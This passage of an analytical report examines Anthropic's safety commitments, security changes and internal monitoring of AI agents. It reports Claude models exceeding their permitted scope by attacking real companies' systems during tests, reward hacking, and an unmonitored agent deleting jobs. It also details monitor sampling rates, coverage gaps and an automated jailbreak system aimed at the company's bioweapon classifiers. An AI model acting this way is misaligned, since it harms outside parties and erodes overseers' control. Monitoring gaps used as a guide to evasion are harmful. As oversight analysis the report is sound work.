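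METR's reviews so far have gone beyond this minimum and have been critical. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. METR's two reviews of the August report appeared about ten and twelve weeks after it, long enough for Anthropic to have newer models in use.

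### What the November determination triggers

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to publish anything immediately. The policy gives Anthropic 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has analyzed publicly. If it had reached that conclusion about a particular model on November 10, the analysis would have been due by December 10. Its actual determination concerned future models and the overall pace of progress, so the deadline does not clearly apply. According to Zinner, the company told investors that more reports would follow.

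The same wording makes it unclear whether the next risk report needs outside review. Review is mandatory only if the report covers a highly capable model, and Anthropic has not publicly said that any particular model has crossed the threshold. Although Anthropic has announced that it met the threshold, on a strict reading it could publish a heavily redacted report in February without an outside review. A more natural reading is that the review in its plan for this threshold applies once it says the threshold has been met, but the footnote to the plan makes it harder to hold Anthropic to that reading. METR's existing access makes another review likely in practice, but Anthropic could settle the question by committing to one now.

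### The Roadmap and the red-teaming goal

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is meant to create pressure inside the company, because public deadlines give staff in different departments a reason to put work on its goals ahead of more commercial projects. All full-time employees, the board and the trust see the full Roadmap, while the public sees a redacted version. Anthropic can change the goals, but says it will try not to weaken them simply because it failed to meet them.

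On February 19, Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal red-teaming method at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined at getting past its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. The program pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and hundreds of people were taking part at the time. Anthropic worried that future attackers, such as large state-sponsored teams, would be more capable than those participants. It called the goal a research problem and had "moderate confidence" of meeting it by the deadline.

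Anthropic built an automated system to get past its biological weapons classifiers and compared it with human attackers in bug bounties that ran from April 20 to September 11. The comparison used eight questions from the bounties, which an attacker had to get a model to answer despite the classifier. For each question and each of three generations of classifiers, Anthropic compared the system's result with the best human submission. The system did better in 23 of the 24 cases and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks to months. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on October 6, almost three months early.

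This is a strong result despite the small test. The 24 comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same eight questions and the classifiers probably share weaknesses, but 23 wins and no losses would still be hard to explain by luck. Beating the best submission in each pair is also harder than beating a typical participant.

However, the result is narrower than the plan in the safety policy, which is to outperform bug bounty participants at testing Anthropic's deployment safeguards in general. The Roadmap goal covered only chemical and biological weapons, and the reported test covered only biological ones. The system might do worse against safeguards for cyberattacks. Finding jailbreaks is also not enough, since someone still has to fix the classifiers. Less than two months after completing the goal, Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers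 improved.

Anthropic set, ran and graded the test. In its short account of the result, it does not explain how it scored the jailbreaks or whether its system had information about the classifiers that outside participants lacked. Having that information would be useful for defense but would make the comparison less fair. Anthropic has promised a longer post, which could answer both questions.

Outsiders can still check some of Anthropic's self-grading. Anthropic keeps the old wording of its goals in a public archive, so anyone can see that it moved one deadline for its security research from May 15 to September 30 and that it missed part of the alignment goal. The archive also shows where Anthropic graded itself generously. One security project was supposed to include small-scale physical security controls, but Anthropic spent most of its effort on software environments and still judged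 that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal.

Readers can compare a grade with the published goal, but they usually cannot inspect the work. In the spring, for example, Anthropic completed a goal on customer data by writing an internal report, which outsiders cannot assess. The policy requires a third-party review about once a year, which covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures but not the quality of the results.

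The "eyes on everything" monitoring goal, due January 1, will be harder to judge than the red-teaming goal, for which Anthropic could measure its jailbreak finder against hundreds of outside competitors. Anthropic's public summary of the monitoring goal calls for "comprehensive" records of critical development work, but only someone with access to the company's systems could tell what was missing from those records.

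## What did Anthropic change in its security?

Anthropic announced a set of security changes on August 31, a month after disclosing that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. Some were a response to those incidents, and others dated from April, when the company had already moved staff from product work to security.

### How Claude models entered real systems

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, a common way to measure hacking ability. A model gets a fictional scenario and must break into a target machine to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic runs these exercises before it releases a model, and leaves off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure what the model can do without them. In these cases, Anthropic also told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular,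 the outside firm that built the exercises, knew about it.

Anthropic started checking its old tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports three incidents among 141,006 test runs, none of which the affected companies had noticed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

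Anthropic initially dated the earliest incident to April. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. This one involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from training and testing and found nothing else as serious.

On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate case in which it had deliberately given models internet access. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 10 of the institute's 122 test runs led to unauthorized actions against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. Mainly because of this case, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", although it thought its formal argument probably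 still supported the lower rating.

Anthropic changed its explanation of its incidents over the summer. In July it said they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had treated the real internet as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model had decided to stop.

By September Anthropic had withdrawn much of that. Its researchers had replayed the incidents from various points, changing the evidence the model saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued its attack in most replays, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether the internet was real, and had been reckless in pursuing a narrow task. It found no sign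 that they had goals beyond the task or had tried to hide.

In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so about 30% of the time, which is still too often to rely on the models to avoid such actions. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

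### Representative Casar's criticism

Representative Greg Casar of Texas led members of Congress in requesting information about the July incidents. Anthropic answered on August 24. Judging by the passages that Casar (2026) quotes in a second letter, the company said the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the behavior, and it mentioned follow-up experiments but gave few of their results.

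Casar called the answer "insufficient". Anthropic had not released its logs or said which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach, or how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year. Casar also wrote that nothing in the answer suggested Anthropic would ever have caught the incidents on its own.

That last criticism is hard to dispute, because Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, and its first search missed the January case. Casar had also asked whether there were more than three incidents, and the company disclosed a fourth later in September.

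Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply to the second letter, but its September assessment answered some of the questions with results from the experiments and a public transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic also reported that the hacking classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a public model, would have blocked the three main incidents. Outsiders can test that claim against only one transcript. METR can check more, because Anthropic has agreed to give it wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

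Anthropic was still private when it made these disclosures. Whether it would now have to tell investors about a similar incident depends partly on how much the incident matters to the business.

### The changes announced on August 31

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) combines new measures with older ones.

| Measure | Began | Status on August 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in hacking tests of unreleased models | July | Over, with new controls in place |
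| Pause in higher-risk reinforcement learning | After the incidents | Mostly over; some training tasks still on hold |
| Stricter isolation and automatic blocking in tests | After the incidents | In force, with further repairs under way |
| Rules for outside testing firms | After the incidents | In force for the resumed tests |
| Overhaul of training tasks | April | In force, with stricter review planned |
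| Transfer of product engineers to security | April | Most teams had met the conditions for returning by early summer |

Before July, Anthropic relied largely on one layer of protection in these tests, the configuration of the environment, so a single mistake was enough to expose real systems. The company has since moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes. It also asks unreleased models to try to escape so that it can fix any weaknesses they find.

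Anthropic also built a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet connections. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. After its own incident, OpenAI adopted a slower system, which according to Fortune (2026) alerts security teams within 30 minutes and pauses the activity if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Blocking an action first is safer when a model can do damage within minutes. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior from the incidents, but the company already knew what that behavior looked like, so a new kind of failure would be a harder test.

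The pause in training addressed the same danger at an earlier stage. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for good results on tasks, some of which give it considerable freedom to operate computers. Anthropic stopped the higher-risk tasks for several weeks while it built a version of the classifier for training, designed so that training would not reward a model for avoiding detection. The pause covered only part of its training, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping development.

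The rules for outside firms apply to anyone who tests unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards. By default, testers should run the exercises without internet access and verify this before every evaluation. They should confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its target tends to try other ways to finish. A monitor should watch each run and end it if the model goes beyond the permitted scope.

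Testers must also tell the model what is off limits with an instruction such as "You should not access the internet," which still applies if the connection turns out to be open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would be false in that case, and Anthropic thinks a false statement of this kind may have led Claude to question whether the systems it saw were real.

In August, Anthropic wrote that it had "asked" testing firms to commit to these practices. By September, it called them requirements for partners. The rules will still need checking, since the original failure was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a specialist firm about a basic setting. Isolation can also fail when the settings are right. Anthropic has reported a low-severity containment failure during an outside partner's test of Mythos 5.1.

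### Changes to training

Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks contributed to the incidents. Some let a model earn its reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, and some are impossible to complete honestly. A model trained on many such tasks may learn to pursue a result by any available means.

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. By spring it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month, rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems. It reinstated those tasks only after repairing them. Flawed tasks still got through afterward, partly because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic is now making warnings harder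 to dismiss.

To test its suspicion, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that it knew were vulnerable to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly.

The experiment is good evidence that training heavily on flawed tasks can produce this behavior, but weaker evidence about the real incidents, because Anthropic filters such tasks out of its normal training, though imperfectly. In September, the company reported that it had found no single root cause. It also found that biased reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training tasks do not directly encourage it. Flawed tasks could still explain the recklessness. Anthropic has added tests for both problems to its pre-release checks, including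 an exercise with a deliberate misconfiguration and no permitted solution.

### The engineers moved to security

About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work. The move was part of a company-wide effort that began in early April, before anyone at Anthropic knew about the cyber incidents, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented it as a new step. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its usual work.

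Anthropic said it made the changes because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced thieves, and because the company was using far more AI agents internally and adding infrastructure quickly. Staff reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, so that a stolen account would be less useful. They set computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which makes it harder for a thief or a model to send data out. They also required internal services to verify each other's identity and retired old shared systems.

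These measures are standard and useful, but Anthropic acknowledges that the effort "missed" evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. While the company was strengthening its own systems, its models were attacking other people's systems from a test environment that Anthropic did not control.

### The standing layers of protection

Anthropic's August risk report lists four kinds of protection that block harmful actions: security for model weights, sandboxes for training and testing, review of code changes, and sandboxes and blocking classifiers for AI agents used inside the company. The table of contents in its April risk update has the same four headings, so these protections were in place before Anthropic discovered the incidents and before the share sale.

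**Model weights.** Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls against theft. One limits how much data can leave the network, which is effective because the weights are very large files. Another requires two people to approve access. Others allow only approved software to run, require physical security keys, and make privileged cloud users prove their identity again every hour. Anthropic redacted caveats about six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Publishing the caveats could help an attacker, but without them readers cannot judge how strong the controls are.

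Anthropic introduced these protections in May 2025 to stop attackers such as criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no leading AI developer can currently stop these attackers. It also expects stopping them to get harder, partly because it is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies.

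Anthropic recommends that any developer at the AI research threshold have protection against state-backed teams. It says it has now reached that threshold, but its own security falls well short of that protection. This is one of the clearest gaps between what the company recommends and what it can do.

A sandbox limits the damage from a model that misbehaves during training or testing. Anthropic has used its own models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview. After the incidents, it reviewed recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach outside systems. It found several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a break-in elsewhere.

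An automated system reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect to catch harmful or careless ones, whether a person or a model wrote them. This review matters more now that Claude writes most of the company's code. However, an AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the AI that wrote the change, so the check is not fully independent.

Anthropic requires its most autonomous internal agents to have either a sandbox or a classifier that examines actions before the agent takes them and blocks any that look dangerous. In one incident from the August report, an agent deleted a large number of computing jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic believes this was a mistake and says its current blocking controls would very likely have prevented the agents from running without permission checks.

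From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting disabled the biological weapons classifiers for Anthropic's human feedback contractors, about 50,000 people who exchanged some 133 million messages with its models. The same setting also disabled the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic later reviewed the stored conversations and found no evidence of concerning misuse, but a safeguard it considered essential had been off for these contractors for eleven months.

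These layers prevent actions, while a separate system reviews records of what models and staff have already done.

### Security goals and the training delay

The Frontier Safety Roadmap has one remaining security goal, "Leveling up across the board", due July 1, 2027. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements to its internal systems. It reasons that an attacker needs only one weak point, so many small repairs may be worth more than one impressive project. On October 19, Anthropic added the physical security of data centers and the security of its computing platforms to the goal, because it is building more of its own data centers and running more servers directly.

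The two "moonshot" projects, which Anthropic graded in October as broadly achieved, were more experimental. In one, staff built prototypes of the company's main research systems under extreme security, including separation from outside networks, and measured how much this would reduce productivity. In May, Anthropic had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future" and had begun using some of the other controls.

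The other project checks that a model's output comes from the weights that are supposed to produce it, which could reveal that someone had replaced the model or altered its output on the way. Anthropic now digitally signs all of its internal model traffic, and the system has already caught one rare, harmless error. Most of the isolation project, by contrast, is still a prototype.

The most concrete security news in November came from Amodei's essay, in which he wrote that Anthropic had delayed full internal use of a frontier model while it continued testing and "strengthened our monitoring and controls" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This delay protects against harm inside the company, whereas the pause on general releases addresses misuse by customers.

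The six-week delay to pretraining is meant to give Anthropic time to improve security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and other reports say the delay applies to training, though Johnson calls it a delay to a release. A delay at this stage is useful because a more capable model is more attractive to thieves and harder to contain if it misbehaves.

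Anthropic can finish some repairs during the six-week delay, but it does not expect to complete the whole "Leveling up" list until July. It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. If it published conditions for starting the new training run, like those it set for its reassigned teams in April, outsiders could see whether it had met them.

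## How does Anthropic monitor its AI systems and staff?

Anthropic stores transcripts of much of what its models do inside the company, and other Claude models search them for signs of trouble. People read about 50 of the cases these models flag each week. By January 1, 2027, the company aims to have records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for worrying behavior by employees as well as models.

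Monitoring matters more as people do less of the research themselves. In the S-1, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic warned that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its work, and that people might then struggle to understand and control them. A researcher who writes and runs an experiment often notices when something odd happens, and Anthropic listed this kind of informal monitoring among its safeguards in its February risk report. But if one model writes the experiment, another runs it and a third summarizes the results, the researcher may see only the summary. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (November 2026) reports that AI agents already generate data and environments for testing new models and help analyze the findings.

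According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without people knowing. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them.

### How a transcript reaches a person

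Anthropic calls its main system offline monitoring because it reviews transcripts after the model has acted. A transcript contains the prompt (everything the model received) and the completion (everything the model produced, including any written reasoning and commands).

Anthropic selects some of these transcripts for two AI reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6 reads only the completions, while Claude Opus 4.8 also reads the prompts, so it can compare what a model did with what someone asked it to do. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives the rates from the report's appendix, which describes the system as of mid-July.

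| Internal activity | What the AI reviewer reads | Share selected |
|---|---|---|
| Completions with written reasoning, from common agent software | Completion | All |
| Completions with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Completion | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
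| Everything else | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, inconsistently |

These rates matter less for long tasks, because each consequential action is another chance for review. If an agent takes ten such actions and Anthropic selects each one independently, the reviewer has a 94% chance of reading at least one at a rate of 25%, and about a 2% chance at a rate of 0.2%. The prompt for a late action usually includes the earlier steps, which probably explains why about half of all text from agent software reaches the second reviewer at some point.

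The AI reviewers flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. A second stage of automated filtering removes false alarms and passes about 50 cases to the company's AI control researchers, who work on limiting the harm a misaligned model could do.

People at Anthropic read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* calculates that they see at most 0.0001% of AI agent activity, or one transcript in a million. It also estimates that OpenAI escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions for review. That is at least ten times Anthropic's share, though the two companies may count sessions differently.

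Most of what agents do is routine, and no staff could read tens of millions of transcripts a week, so human review of only a tiny share is not in itself a failure. But it means the system is only as useful as its automated filter. If the filter discards a serious case along with the false alarms, a person will probably never see it.

On August 31, Anthropic said that since the August report it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, though it gave no new rates. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

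### Training runs and evaluations

In training, Anthropic mainly looks for tasks that teach a model bad habits. It has built tools for this since Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it noticed only late in training that the model tended to cheat. The tools began as a handful of classifiers and now automatically review every training environment before and during a run. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes one check for environments that might encourage a model to seek power. Models score the environments, and people examine the highest-scoring ones.

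Warning signs can be subtle. Before Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training in February, the model had started leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward that Anthropic had meant to encourage honesty.

Anthropic monitored evaluations less thoroughly. Before August, it watched some of the riskiest tests in real time, but for the rest it generally had AI review only a sample of transcripts afterward. According to the security commentary, the incidents that led the company to raise its misalignment rating all occurred in the category with the 0.2% rate. Anthropic has since added the real-time classifier that blocks escape attempts.

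Anthropic can search much more than a sample of transcripts when it has a reason to. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched 481 million old transcripts after the break-ins. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it worked, though Anthropic already knew what the incidents looked like when it designed the search.

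Anthropic has also begun to publish more of the minor cases it sees. In October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and working around limits on its access to data and web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. The company notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behavior much less severe than the summer's break-ins.

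### How reliable the monitors are

Anthropic tests its monitors by creating synthetic attack transcripts, which are made-up records of a model misbehaving, and measuring how often the monitors flag them. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, which looks at results from before the August report, points out that Anthropic had published how often the monitors flagged the attacks but not how often the attacks got through the later filters to a human reviewer. For example, if the monitors flag 90 out of 100 attacks and the filters discard 40 of those, reviewers see 50, but the published figure is 90%.

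GovAI recommends that companies report the share of attacks that reach human review and the share of model output they monitor for each type of use. The August report gives figures for the second. GovAI also says that, as far as it knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about offline monitoring.

An employee of METR, an outside organization, also spent three weeks in February and March looking for ways to defeat the monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had fixed only some of them by August. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on April 7 and clarified three days later that the red-teaming it described had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the text of the part of the August report that relies on the monitors, but did not test the monitors again.

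The last stage, where people decide what to do about a flag, is the least tested. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that a METR pilot covered most questions about what monitors see and how accurate they are, and recommends that future assessments also examine whether people review flags quickly and act on them. Anthropic's experience with training tasks, where reviewers dismissed correct warnings, suggests that this stage needs testing. The paper adds that findings go out of date quickly because companies keep changing both their monitoring and their internal use of AI.

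Anthropic relies on the monitors when it argues that the risk from misaligned models is low. It says a model trying to cause a catastrophe from inside the company would have to reason about its plan many times, and that monitors would catch it at least once. As in the sampling calculation above, small chances of detection add up over many actions, but only if the misses are independent. A monitor that fails to recognize a certain kind of behavior may miss it every time.

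Another of Mowshowitz's objections to the argument is that Anthropic already detects and tolerates some misbehavior by its models, so the dangerous kind might not stand out. The argument also assumes that models cannot do much harmful planning without writing it down. Anthropic thinks its current models probably lack a strong ability to do this, but acknowledges that it could be wrong.

Anthropic has also made a training mistake that weakens this assumption. Developers generally try not to reward or penalize a model for its written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), because the model might learn to write reasoning that looks harmless whatever it intends to do. Anthropic found that it had accidentally rewarded or penalized this reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*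 concludes that such errors significantly reduce confidence in monitoring a model's reasoning. The most recent error it describes affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic traced the problem to misconfigured software and added technical protections when it rebuilt its training system in April.

### What the monitors missed

Anthropic says in the August report that its monitoring does not cover all use of agents inside the company and that there are simple ways to turn it off. It removed the details from the public version to keep them out of search engines and the training data of future models. This is a sensible precaution, but it leaves readers unable to judge how serious the weaknesses are.

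Anthropic's monitoring missed an incident in which an AI agent deleted computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. An employee whose AI use was not being logged had given an agent an open-ended task there. That agent started several others, which were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted the jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but cannot confirm this without a record. When the August report came out, offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all activity on sensitive clusters.

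Mowshowitz asks whether Anthropic would notice if its models were badly misbehaving, citing its late discovery of the break-ins during testing. The doubt is reasonable, but these cases are not a fair sample of the monitors' work, because a problem that a monitor catches early is less likely to become an incident that anyone writes about. The cases show that serious events can go unnoticed, but not how often the monitors succeed.

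### Eleven months without biological weapons filters

The longest known failure left Anthropic's human feedback contractors without biological weapons filters until April 2026. Outside vendors hire these contractors to talk to the models and judge the answers, and most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations. The setting that switched off the filters was meant only for internal use.

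The same setting turned off the record of flags, so an employee who checked for flagged conversations would have found none, even if a contractor had asked a dangerous question. The Next Web reports that anyone looking for such a conversation later would have had to go back to the original transcripts.

Other checks did not make up for the filters being off. In its February risk report, published during that time, Anthropic "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It also relied on vendors to screen contractors, and many of those vendors could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic plans for.

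In April, the month the gap ended, an outside tip led Anthropic to a second failure on these platforms. A few contractors had used an access key they had obtained to reach models outside their assigned work. These models included Mythos Preview, which was available to them without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Anthropic may have discovered the missing filters while investigating the key, but neither The Next Web nor the security commentary explains how it found the problem.

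Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent through the platforms during the eleven months. Sonnet 5 rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors whose job was to test the models with dangerous requests. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378 from contractors. They found nothing clearly concerning, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

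The review is fairly reassuring because it covered all the messages, not just a sample. Its weakest part is the group of 378. Anthropic acknowledges that before April someone planning an attack could probably have got a job testing its models, and their dangerous requests would have looked like ordinary work. Staff read fewer than one in ten of those transcripts.

Afterward, Anthropic raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" seem more likely. A routine test would probably have revealed this issue within days. A tester could have used each platform to send a request that the filter was supposed to block, then checked that it was blocked and logged.

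### The "eyes on everything" plan

For its "eyes on everything" goal, Anthropic plans to keep its records of critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for security threats and concerning behavior by insiders, "both human and AI". It wants to prevent theft or sabotage of its models and to be sure that nobody, including a model, has manipulated their training.

If a new model turned out to have an unexplained bias, for instance, investigators with complete records could trace each change to its training data and see who or what made the change, on whose instructions, and who approved it. It makes sense to cover people and models in the same records because an agent usually works on an employee's behalf, and a log of the agent's actions alone might not show which of them was responsible.

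Besides offline monitoring, Anthropic already has automated review of code changes and a central security system that looks for unusual activity. Since April, it has also made unexpected behavior on its computers easier to see as it happens. The August report and the job deletion show that Anthropic still lacked records for some employees and some of the most sensitive clusters at that time. Its expansion of monitoring on August 31 may have closed part of that gap, but covered only "most" other agent use.

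The goal was still open in the October 19 version of the Roadmap. Its title is "Moving toward" an eyes-on-everything state, which is weaker than the safety policy's plan to achieve one. Anthropic could therefore grade the goal as complete in January even if some activity is still unrecorded.

Anthropic has already tried a small version of the search it has in mind. While preparing the August report, it gave Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything. After 24 minutes, the model reported that the section on misalignment was largely faithful, but that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It objected to the complete redaction of an incident it considered important. It also reported, based on the internal record, that senior staff had disagreed about raising the misalignment rating. Anthropic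 published the criticisms and called them fair.

The trial suggests that AI can quickly find things in a company's records that its managers might prefer to leave out. It provides less evidence about whether a Claude model would expose misconduct by another Claude model. Mythos 5 pointed out this conflict of interest at the start of its review.

More complete records will also produce more flags. Anthropic's stated goal includes having AI analyze the records but does not cover how much people will read. If people continue to review about 50 cases a week as the records grow, the share they see will fall further, and Anthropic will depend even more on its models to choose which cases people see.

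## What limits has Anthropic set on using its models to build their successors?

Anthropic's monitoring applies to any work Claude does inside the company. Anthropic has also described three limits specific to building the next Claude. It is considering a rule requiring people to stay in control of frontier development. It has adopted a 14-day waiting period before a new model can contribute to research on later ones, and it has delayed the next generation of models by at least six weeks.

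### Human control

In its November filings, Anthropic told investors that it did not expect to be able to let Claude build successive frontier models safely without meaningful human supervision. It was considering changing its safety policy to require human control, but had not done so when it last updated its policy page, on December 2.

Anthropic gave investors a forecast about safety but did not promise to keep people in charge. Amodei took a firmer line in his November 30 essay. It describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a range of activities, from mundane ones, such as having Claude write code to filter training data, to what he calls "full RSI", in which each model builds its successor with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI may be capable of full RSI in the near future and that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do it".

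The strength of a human-control rule would depend on what counts as control. Suppose AI agents propose a new training method, run the experiments and write a two-page summary, and a researcher approves the method after ten minutes, perhaps without understanding it. A rule that required only a signature would allow this. A stricter rule would prevent it by requiring the researcher to explain why the method works, or to check the main experiments without the agents' help.

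The signature rule would probably change little at Anthropic today, because METR understood in October that AI could not yet contribute fully autonomously to the most important parts of training. The stricter rule would slow research, and would slow it more as AI did more of the work.

### What the waiting period covers

For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic has committed to keep it out of research meant to make later models more capable. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, quotes the one-sentence commitment in full in a critical response, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could grow over time.

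It is unclear whose frontier the sentence refers to. If Anthropic trained a model that beat all its own earlier models but not a rival's, the wait would apply only if "frontier" means Anthropic's own. Small updates are also a problem, because five in a row might each be too minor to count as an advance but together amount to a new generation.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong before Amodei's essay was published, proposes a rule that addresses this problem. A model must wait if it is substantially more capable than the last model that completed a wait. The fifth small update would therefore have to wait, because it would be compared with the model that came before all five.

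It is also unclear when the 14 days start. Read literally, Anthropic's sentence restricts a model only after its training ends. But developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model. The sentence does not clearly stop staff from using one for research a week before training ends, though doing so would defeat the purpose of the restriction.

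The 14-day restriction covers only research aimed at improving capabilities, so staff could still use the new model for safety research, security or product work. Some projects fit more than one category. For example, repairing a flawed training task can make the next model both better behaved and more capable. Anthropic decides how to classify such projects.

The restriction is narrow, so a new model could be working inside the company from its first day. The waiting period therefore does little to contain a model that turns out to be misaligned. The proposal by annawang is much stricter and would allow only safety testing until the waiting period ended.

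The commitment does not prevent Anthropic from continuing to use older Claude models for capabilities research during a new model's waiting period. This greatly reduces the effect of the waiting period.

Anthropic has not said who will verify that it keeps to these limits. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described embedded evaluators as the key step for making any commitment on pace verifiable, so METR is the obvious candidate. Whoever does it would need to know when training ended and what people and agents then used the model for.

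The date is easier to establish than the purpose of the work. In annawang's scheme, the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, and time is counted from when the auditor receives it. The developer could not later swap in a different model, because its fingerprint would not match. Anthropic already digitally signs its internal model traffic, which might help an auditor confirm which model did a piece of work. Someone with access to the records would still have to judge what the work was for.

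There may be nothing to check yet. Anthropic has not started pretraining its next generation of models, so that generation's waiting period is probably months away. A new model built on earlier pretraining could finish sooner, though.

### How much 14 days slows development

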